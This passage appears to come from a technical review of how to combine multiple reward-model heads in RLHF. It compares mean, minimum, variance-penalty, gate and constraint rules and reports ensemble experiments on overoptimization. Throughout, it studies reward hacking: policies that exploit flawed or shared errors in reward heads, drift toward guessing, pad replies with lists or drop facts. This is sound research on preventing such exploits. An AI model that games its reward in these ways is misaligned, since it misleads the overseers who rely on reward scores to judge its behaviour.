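The weight grows while the head is below its threshold and shrinks once the head is above it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a more general version, with fixed weights on some heads and multipliers on the others. At any moment, the rule is a weighted sum.

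If a head overrates responses, the policy meets its threshold easily. The head's multiplier then falls towards zero, which removes the incentive to exploit it further, although true quality may still be below the threshold. An underrating head causes more trouble. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, but the head never scores an honest response above 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier grows by at least 0.01 per update as long as the policy keeps producing honest responses. After 1,000 updates, one point on this head is worth at least ten points of task reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids this growth by using a fixed penalty weight, which applies only while the average cost exceeds its limit.

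Moskovitz and colleagues also use constraints to keep each head's score from rising past its "proxy point", beyond which a separate evaluation starts to fall. An equality constraint pulls the score back if it overshoots. A basic inequality constraint only stops rewarding the head, so the score may still drift past the point as other scores rise. Different heads stop being useful at different scores, so the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts. Finding proxy points requires queries to the gold evaluator. The points also depend on how the heads are correlated, so finding them one head at a time can give the wrong targets.

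### Making secondary heads conditional

Li and colleagues propose a gate that counts secondary heads only when the response passes a primary one. With $g = 1$ and two yes-or-no heads for correctness and brevity, a correct response scores 1 if it is short and 0.5 if it is long, and a wrong response scores 0.

We can compare this with the mean and the minimum using two strategies with invented success rates. Guessing always produces a short answer, which is right 10% of the time. Working the problem out produces a short, right answer 10% of the time, a long, right answer 27% of the time, and a long, wrong answer the other 63% of the time.

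| Rule | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for working it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.235 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate | 0.10 | 0.235 |

The mean favours guessing, although both heads are accurate. The minimum favours neither strategy, since it gives no reward to a correct answer that is too long.

If a secondary head is flawed, the gate limits the damage. The policy may learn to add apologies, but they earn reward only when the answer is right. If the primary head is flawed, any response that it wrongly scores highly can receive the secondary rewards as well. To choose the primary head, Li and colleagues briefly train a policy on each head alone and measure the KL divergence per token. They pick the head that moves the policy least, reasoning that exploits usually take a policy far from its ordinary responses. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee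 that a head reflects the true goal.

### One head overrates the exploit

Three pairs of responses each contain an honest response that is truly better and another that exploits an error. In one pair, the honest response scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and the exploiting response scores (0.5, 0.5, 1.4) because the third head overrates it.

The mean is 0.6 for the honest response and 0.8 for the exploit, so the mean rule favours the exploit. The minimum is 0.6 for the honest response and 0.5 for the exploit, so the minimum rule favours the honest response. The exploit's scores have a variance of 0.18, so the variance penalty reduces its reward to $0.8 - 0.18\lambda$, which is below 0.6 only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the exploit still scores higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.6.

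The product also favours the exploit, by 0.35 to 0.216, although it sounds stricter than the mean. If the experimenter caps the third score at 1, the exploit's product is still higher, at 0.25. Converting the scores into yes-or-no verdicts with a pass mark of 0.55 fixes this, because the exploit then fails two heads and its product is 0. The protection comes from the pass mark rather than the multiplication. The gate has the same weakness as the product when its primary head gives partial scores.

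An upper limit of 0.6 on the third head's average could also work, but only once the multiplier has grown large enough. If each head starts with a weight of one third, the honest response earns more only after the multiplier has lowered the third head's weight by more than 0.25.

### Every head overrates the exploit

Suppose the exploit scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and the honest response again scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Every rule whose reward rises with each head's score, including the minimum, the product and the log-sigmoid sum, gives the exploit a higher reward. A variance penalty doesn't change this, because the variance across heads is zero for both responses.

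This can easily happen with heads that share a target, because they often learn from the same data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* explains that several reward models may all overrate responses unlike their training data, and that such responses become more frequent as the policy changes. An upper limit on each head would stop the scores from rising, but when the same paper tested such a constraint, the gold score kept changing while the proxy score stayed near its threshold.

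### The flawed head gives the lowest score

In the last pair, the honest response scores (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) and the exploit scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The third head is again flawed. It might be a tone head that scores a vague, apologetic answer higher than a blunt but correct one.

The mean scores the honest response higher, by 0.63 to 0.5, but the minimum scores the exploit higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. The minimum therefore rewards the policy for losing 0.3 points on each of two accurate heads to gain 0.2 on a flawed one. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the honest response by 7.4 under the minimum. Under the mean, it multiplies the odds of the honest response relative to the exploit by about 3.8.

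Here are the rewards in all three cases, with the honest response first in each cell. The log-sigmoid sum uses a reference score of 0.6 for every head. The gate uses the first head as primary, with $g = 1$ and unmodified scores.

| Rule | One head overrates | All heads overrate | Flawed head is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 vs 0.80 | 0.60 vs 0.90 | 0.63 vs 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.60 vs 0.50 | 0.60 vs 0.90 | 0.30 vs 0.50 |
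| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.60 vs 0.71 | 0.60 vs 0.90 | 0.61 vs 0.50 |
| Mean − 1.5 × variance | 0.60 vs 0.53 | 0.60 vs 0.90 | 0.55 vs 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −2.08 vs −1.86 | −2.08 vs −1.66 | −2.05 vs −2.23 |
| Product | 0.22 vs 0.35 | 0.22 vs 0.73 | 0.19 vs 0.13 |
| Gate | 0.44 vs 0.48 | 0.44 vs 0.84 | 0.56 vs 0.33 |

A variance penalty with $\lambda = 1.5$ does best here, but only because 1.5 falls within the range that works for these scores. $\lambda$ has to be above 1.1 to reject the exploit when one head overrates it, and below 2.4 to accept the honest response when the flawed head gives the lowest score. An experimenter can't calculate that range without already knowing the heads' errors.

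Taking the minimum protects against a head that overrates a response if another head scores that response low enough. But it also puts all the optimization pressure on the lowest-scoring head. If that head is the flawed one, a policy trained on the minimum gains more reward by exploiting it than a policy trained on the mean would.

Adding heads makes it more likely that at least one of them underrates a good response. If each head independently underrates 5% of good responses, the minimum score is too low for 14% of good responses with three heads and 40% with ten.

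### How changing one head's units changes the result

Suppose the developer reports the third head on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. In the last pair, the honest response now scores (0.8, 0.8, 3) and the exploit scores (0.5, 0.5, 5). The results under both the minimum and the sum reverse:

| Scale of the third head | Minimum, honest vs exploit | Sum, honest vs exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 vs 0.5 | 1.9 vs 1.5 |
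| 0 to 10 | 0.8 vs 0.5 | 4.6 vs 6.0 |

The third head is no longer the lowest, so its error doesn't affect the minimum, but it dominates the sum. The ranking under the product is unchanged because both products are ten times larger.

The effect of the variance penalty depends on the units of the scores, even when all heads share them. If every score in the first pair were ten times larger, the gap between the means would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the smallest $\lambda$ that rejects the exploit would fall from 1.1 to 0.11. A value that works for one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

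Learned heads can also have arbitrary offsets that differ by prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. These offsets don't affect how a sum ranks responses to one prompt, but they can make one head the lowest for every response to that prompt. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes them, while standardizing each head across a large reference set does not.

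GRPO adds its own sensitivity to scale. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each head's score correlates with the advantage when a policy trains on the sum. For uncorrelated heads and large groups, the correlation is the head's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two heads have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the head with the smaller spread barely affects the updates. In one of the paper's translation examples, a policy trained on a sum of accuracy and Japanese readability answered in English, which the readability head scored at 0.99.

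MO-GRPO instead gives each of $K$ uncorrelated heads a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$. Multiplying a head's scores by a positive number or adding a constant no longer changes the ranking. However, MO-GRPO gives a flawed head the same influence as an accurate one.

Giving an unreliable head a small weight may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose the reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a short one, and a group of eight responses contains two short answers and no correct ones. The short answers earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each short answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the weight on brevity were 0.001. Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe when some prompts are so hard that a whole group can fail.

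*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar cancellation in agents that received a small bonus at each step for changes in a prediction score. Varying the bonus over a tenfold range produced no trend in the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

### Weights based on accuracy

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a developer can give more weight to the heads that seem most reliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a head's ratings spread over the possible values. They had a language model rate pairs of responses by ten safety rules and found that rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that humans preferred. On one data set, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96. They therefore set the weights to

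$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of head $k$ and $\tau$ is 2 by default. A head with an entropy of 0.7 nats gets about twice the weight of one with 2.1. On the safety section of RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, this raised accuracy to 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights.

Li, Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy on fixed pairs and did not train a policy on the combined reward. Those pairs contain existing responses, whereas an optimizer searches for new ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that overoptimization came with a sharp rise in tokens that were unlikely under the reward model's training data. A fixed test set contains few responses with such tokens, so it can't show how the heads will score them.

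Accuracy also counts each pair once and ignores the size of the error. If a reward scores the worse response higher in one pair out of 1,000, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, whether the error is 0.01 points or 10. Training can make the feature that caused that error common, and a larger error gives the policy a stronger incentive to use it.

Entropy weights could even favour a head with a rare but serious flaw. For example, a head might give 1 to the 0.1% of responses that contain a particular phrase and 0.5 to all others. Its entropy would be only about 0.008 nats, so it would receive close to the largest possible weight. It would hardly change the combined reward's accuracy on ordinary pairs, but a policy trained on that reward could raise its score by using the phrase in every response.

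## Do several heads trained on the same target protect one another?

Same-target heads protect one another from errors that only some of them make, but not from errors they all share. If four heads score a response 0.5 and a fifth scores it 1.4, the disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong, and taking the minimum or penalizing variance can lower the combined reward. If all five mistakenly score it 1.4, neither method can distinguish it from a response that deserves that score.

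*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the scores from an ensemble, a group of heads with the same target, can't reveal an error that all the heads share. If a response's true quality were lower by some amount and every head's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its heads are wrong together on the same response.

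### How often are all the heads wrong at once?

Suppose each of $k$ heads seriously overrates a random response with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, all of them do so with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.2$, that is 0.8% for three heads and 0.03% for five.

Heads trained on the same data usually have some errors in common. In a simple model of this, there is a probability $c$ that all the heads make the same judgement of a response, right or wrong, and otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two heads' errors is then exactly $c$, and the probability of a unanimous error is

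$$P_{\text{all}} = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^k$$

Extra heads shrink only the second term:

| Correlation $c$ | One head | Three heads | Five heads | Unlimited heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With five heads, a correlation of 0.1 makes a unanimous error about 63 times as common as it would be if the heads erred independently. The figure depends on how the errors cluster. If responses instead vary smoothly in how misleading they are (following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), all five heads err together in 0.35% of cases rather than 2.0%. The correlation between pairs of heads is therefore not enough to predict how often the whole ensemble fails.

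An optimizer also searches for these failures. With five independent heads, a best-of-256 search has an 8% chance of including at least one response that every head overrates. Under the first model, that chance rises above 99% if the heads' correlation is 0.1. Even with independent heads, it reaches 98% when the search covers $n = 12{,}500$ responses. An ensemble makes exploits rarer, so the optimizer has to search more responses to find one.

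The mean has a similar limit. If each head's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

is the effective number of independent heads. Five heads with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of such heads is worth more than 2. For normally distributed errors, the largest average error among $n$ responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n / k_{\text{eff}}}$. Reaching the same error with an ensemble therefore requires $\log n$ to be $k_{\text{eff}}$ times larger. An error that one head typically makes at $n = 32$ appears at about $n = 320$ with the five correlated heads, but only at about 34 million with five independent ones.

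Real judges seem closer to the first case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because the experiment measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model's scores makes all the judges appear wrong in the same direction.

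### Five reward models that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial values of the scoring head and the order of the training examples. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% or 35% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

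The researchers first applied best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold score was higher than the average single model's by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with 25% of labels flipped. The mean overoptimized with the noisy labels, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. Yet the final responses from all three rules had almost the same win rates against those chosen by single reward models (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty). In this case, most of the benefit came from using five heads rather than from the choice of rule.

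The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. These are win rates against policies trained on single reward models, all with 25% of labels flipped:

| Reward model size and optimizer | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimized under the minimum and variance-penalty rules, though less than with a single reward model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline in gold score under both rules. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score. The curves in Coste and colleagues' main comparison show each method with the coefficient that gave it the highest final gold score.

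Most of the PPO runs stayed below a reported divergence of 150 nats, and the plots stop there. That figure is hard to compare with other experiments because the researchers used half the average squared log probability ratio, which approximates KL divergence well only when the two policies are close.

The experiment also gives direct evidence of how ensembles help. With noisy labels, the variance among the five heads' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that only some heads overrated.

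Seeds also affected how exploitable each reward model was. In one group of five, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did. A developer can't easily pick the robust model in advance, which is a good reason to use several. Adding a fourth head made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

### Changing the pretraining as well

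Reward models that start from the same pretrained network may make the same scoring errors. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models, using a different seed for each, to compare ensembles of five reward models from the same pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs.

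The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preferences, with no artificial label noise. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for both summary tasks and a small PaLM 2 model for the assistant task. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, served as the main evaluator. For the largest reward models, the researchers also used a judge that was not trained on the preference data, PaLM 2-Large.

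Reward models from the same pretraining run shared errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from that model's pretraining run gave the same summaries 2.63, and reward models from different runs gave them 2.35. Comparing scores within one pretraining run therefore reveals less than half of the inflation found by comparing across runs. All of the models learned from the same preferences, so the true inflation may be larger.

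These are best-of-n win rates against the starting policy's responses, with the 3-billion-parameter reward models used for selection and the larger T5 model used for evaluation. The KL divergence is at most 3.2 nats for Reddit summaries ($n = 64$) and 2.5 nats for the assistant ($n = 32$).

| Reward | Reddit summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
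| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining helped with both the mean and the minimum, and the mean did better than the minimum in every comparison. The researchers also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and concluded that the mean was usually the best or close to it.

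Reinforcement learning applied much more pressure. The researchers trained a separate policy at each strength of KL penalty, usually for 20,000 steps. A smaller penalty coefficient lets the policy move further from the initial policy. The scores below are the evaluator's averages for Reddit summaries, with the mean as the ensemble rule.

| Reward models | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
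| 220 million, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million, separate pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million, same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million, separate pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, every version overoptimized. Scores fell from their best value to their last by 1.39 for single models, 0.92 for ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and 0.47 for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. With the 770-million-parameter models, only separate pretraining prevented a decline over this range. The same coefficient can produce different KL divergences, but the separately pretrained ensembles also did better when the researchers plotted scores against KL divergence.

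Some exploits survived even when the reward models were pretrained separately. After training on the mean of five such models, the assistant wrote about half of its replies as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

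Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it for examples far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The lists are a less clear case of this, because only three of the five reward models, used alone, produced policies that wrote lists in about half their replies. The other two may have valued lists less. If so, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores could have limited the habit, but the mean was the only ensemble method for which the researchers tracked it.

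### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and can prevent it in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The two sets of results differ less than these conclusions suggest, because Coste and colleagues also found overoptimization in PPO without a KL penalty.

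Diversity can't explain the rest of the difference between the results, because the five reward models in the more favourable experiment shared a pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this kind of ensemble gives weaker protection.

The labels are a more likely explanation. Randomly flipped labels have no pattern for every reward model to learn, so fitting them produces errors that vary with the seed. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the heads disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. Human preferences do contain patterns, such as annotators' slight preference for longer summaries, which all the reward models could learn to overvalue. Extra heads average out errors that vary with the seed much better than errors the models share. This can't account for the lists, though, which were equally common in preferred and rejected replies.

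The studies also used different evaluators. Coste and colleagues scored responses with the same gold model that had produced the labels, so any quirk in its preferences counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a more independent judge, and it detected more reward hacking than their T5 evaluator did. In most cases they also trained policies for longer, which allowed more time to learn exploits.

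Neither experiment isolated these differences. An experimenter could do so by training two ensembles on gold labels with the same share of errors, flipping labels at random for one ensemble and only on pairs where the shorter response won for the other. If the explanation about labels is right, the ensemble with random errors should resist overoptimization much better.

Label noise could also explain why the two groups preferred different rules. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance helps most when individual heads make large, separate errors, as small reward models trained on noisy labels are likely to do. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean for Reddit summaries when the reward models were small.

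Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one pessimistic formula. For $k$ equally trusted heads, it is

$$\tilde r = -t \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/t}\Big)$$

A large $t$ gives the mean and a $t$ near zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2t$. For scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4, the exact formula gives 0.72 at $t = 1$ and 0.54 at $t = 0.1$. But if all three heads score a response 0.9, it gives 0.9 at every $t$, so adjusting the degree of pessimism has no effect when the heads agree.

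### Heads that share one network

Training several separate reward models is expensive, so developers often put several heads on one network. A linear head $k$ multiplies the network's final internal state $h$ by its own weights $w_k$. The difference between its scores for two responses is

$$r_k(y_1) - r_k(y_2) = w_k \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

If the network represents an invented citation in almost the same way as a real one, every head with weights of ordinary size will score the two almost equally. The heads can weight the network's features differently, but they can't pick up a distinction that the network doesn't represent.

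Heads trained on a frozen network have less room to disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a reward model that has ten heads on a frozen Gemma-2B network and only 20,480 trainable parameters. Fitting linear heads to frozen features with the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex problem, so different heads can't settle in separate local minima. With enough training on the same data, the heads reach essentially the same loss and differ mainly in directions that the data don't determine. Their disagreement may flag a response with unfamiliar features, but it won't flag a familiar feature that all of them learned to overvalue from the data.

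One design in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses small multilayer heads and adds a penalty that pulls each one towards its own random starting point. This should preserve some of the variety among heads, but it can't restore information missing from the shared network.

The main early test of shared heads gave an encouraging result. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three linear heads on one network with three separate reward models, and both with a single reward model. They fine-tuned the shared network along with its heads. The proxies and the policy were 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models, and the gold model was a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Both ensembles used the minimum of their members' rewards. The main text mentions no artificial label noise.

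The researchers ran PPO for 15 epochs with three seeds per method and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. With the single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three shared heads avoided most of this decline and reached about the same gold reward as the three separate models. They also took much less compute to train, because the shared model was trained for one pass through the preference data and each separate model for three.

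This result shows that shared heads can match separate models with the same pretraining, the weaker kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison, but not that they can match models with separate pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues compared policies only under the minimum, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having several heads from the benefit of pessimism. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from using four instead of three, but Ahmed and colleagues used three heads because, they write, that earlier work had found no gain from using more.

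Other evidence supports giving each ensemble member more of its own network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. LoRA adds small trainable matrices inside the network, so each member can change how it represents a response as well as how it scores the response, while using far fewer resources than a separate model.

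### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly support the more cautious conclusion. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the RLHF process four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Some versions then trained the policy on the mean or minimum of all the reward models so far. If each reward model learns only from its own round, the ensemble members differ in training data as well as seeds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds in every version. Pooling the preference data from all rounds was especially effective at raising the gold score.

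*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports a less favourable result for training on the minimum of an ensemble. With TinyLlama as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gold model, policies trained this way overoptimized, as did those trained with ordinary PPO. The paper introduces a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to tune the ensemble carefully.

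The 2026 experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* used exact answers to school mathematics problems as the gold standard. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the mean of five judges gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty gave 13 each, and using the single judge that had done best on separate problems gave 9. Compared with the average single judge, the ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The experiment gives modest support for ensembles but can't show which rule is best.

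These tests used small models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The policy in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues had 410 million parameters, and the model that wrote the mathematics answers had 360 million. *RewardUQ*, a broader comparison, finds that a reward model's size and starting network matter most, but it measures accuracy and calibration on fixed data rather than the effect on a trained policy. Cost is one obstacle to larger tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls ensembles prohibitively expensive for language models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain.

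Another reason for caution is that the three older experiments used PPO for reinforcement learning, while many developers now use GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* points out that GRPO's standardization can amplify the scores a reward model is least certain about. This can undo the protection from averaging, just as it can undo the effect of giving an unreliable head a small weight.

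Suppose a group contains eight equally good responses and one of five heads overrates one response by 1 point. Averaging the heads reduces the error to 0.2 points, but the overrated response still has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the policy trained on the flawed head alone. Taking the minimum of the heads gives all eight responses the same reward, so the error has no effect. Averaging does help when the responses differ in quality, because it makes the error smaller relative to those differences.

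## Which rules hold up when the heads reward different things?

When heads measure different things, a low score on one doesn't suggest that a high score on another is wrong. The developer has to decide how far the policy should pursue each quality. Moskovitz and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023, in what they believed was the first study of overoptimization in a reward built from several components.

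They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One head, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the wording of a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. For the evaluation score, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

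### Where each component stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each head alone, with five seeds and no KL penalty. For both heads, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the head's score increased. A head's proxy point is its score when the evaluation score peaks.

They then plotted the evaluation score against both heads' scores together and fitted a smooth surface to the data from all ten runs. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores than the heads' separate peaks, and they attribute this difference to correlation between the heads.

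An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluation score is highest when both heads score 1, and falls with the squared distance from that point. A policy trained on the first head also gains half a point on the second for every point on the first. Its evaluation score peaks when the first head reaches 1.2 and the second reaches 0.6, because until then the gains on the second head outweigh the loss from overshooting on the first. If the second head instead loses half a point for every point on the first, the peak comes when the first head reaches 0.4, and neither peak is the right target for a policy trained on both heads.

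The experiment is weaker evidence about correlation itself, because it covered only one pair of heads and the researchers did not vary how strongly the two were correlated. They also predicted the joint peak from the fitted surface, since no run had reached it.

### Training up to the peaks

The next step was to train policies that reach these points and go no further. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of doing this with PPO on a fixed weighted sum:

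| Version | What the policy aims for | Condition on each head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the starting policy | At or above its proxy point | Better than the fixed sum, but intent overshot its point |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the starting policy | Exactly at its proxy point | Slightly better than μ-PPO by the end |
| All-PPO | A high weighted sum | At or below its proxy point | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, with unstable training |
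| PPO-SAT | Small squared misses, with fixed weights | None beyond the penalty for missing | Worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |

The two successful versions minimize KL divergence while requiring each head's score to reach a target. Once a head reaches its target, raising its score further does not improve the objective.

When the researchers lowered both targets by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they raised both by 10%, the policy kept optimizing the heads past their useful range and ended up worse. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from the single-head runs.

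Constraints also helped in longer training runs. Fixed weights that worked well for a 128,000-step run were less reliable when the run was three times as long, while the constrained policy stayed more stable.

These results rely on extensive access to the evaluation score. The researchers used it both to set the targets and to judge the outcome, so the final scores are probably somewhat inflated. The comparison was still fairly even, because they also used ten runs to tune the fixed weights. Another variant searched for good targets during a single run of 256,000 steps and reached a strong score with far less training overall. The researchers caution that only a small range of targets was feasible, so the search may have started near a good answer.

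*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later applies the method to a single learned reward model. It again minimizes KL divergence while constraining that model, and it uses a gold model to locate the proxy point. Because it has only one head, it tests the stopping point but not the balance between heads.

The paper criticizes such constraints for ignoring which responses the reward model can score accurately. In its experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only tokens plausible under the reward model's training data, but on only 58.1% when they contained implausible tokens. A policy could therefore hold its proxy score at the target while moving towards responses that the proxy scores inaccurately. This may be why the gold score kept changing in the port even though the proxy score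 stayed near its limit.

### Why the easier reward wins

Constraints of this kind need gold scores to set the targets, and many developers simply add the heads together instead. Li and colleagues analysed what happens then in a model with one prompt and two accurate yes-or-no heads, one for a primary quality and one for a secondary quality. With correctness and brevity as the two qualities, the policy chooses among three behaviours with these chances of success:

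| Behaviour | Correct and short | Only correct | Only short | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Work it out | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that working the problem out succeeds when the response doesn't satisfy both heads. Working the problem out sometimes gives a wrong answer, while a guess is always short.

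Let $f(1,0)$ be the combined reward for a response that is only correct. A symmetric rule treats the heads interchangeably, so a response that is only short earns the same amount. The average reward for guessing then exceeds the average reward for working the problem out by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

This is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, guessing is right 10% of the time and working out the answer is right 91%. Yet under the mean rule, guessing earns 0.55 on average and working out the answer earns 0.505.

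By the theorem, GRPO will find this advantage from any starting policy. The theorem covers every symmetric rule that gives more reward for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the probability of guessing tends to 1, even if the policy begins by working out nearly every problem.

The proof uses the fact that a response's standardized advantage never falls when its own reward rises. Both behaviours achieve joint successes equally often. In the remaining cases, a guess always earns the reward for one success, while careful work earns it only a fraction $\rho$ of the time. Guessing therefore has the higher average advantage, whatever rewards the other responses in the group receive.

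Guessing can begin to take over late in training. Li and colleagues simulated a policy that initially gave up 50% of the time, guessed 5% of the time and worked the problem out 45% of the time. With the values of $\eta$ and $\rho$ above, training first made the policy work the problem out more often. Guessing then took over, and its probability reached 99% after 10,235 updates.

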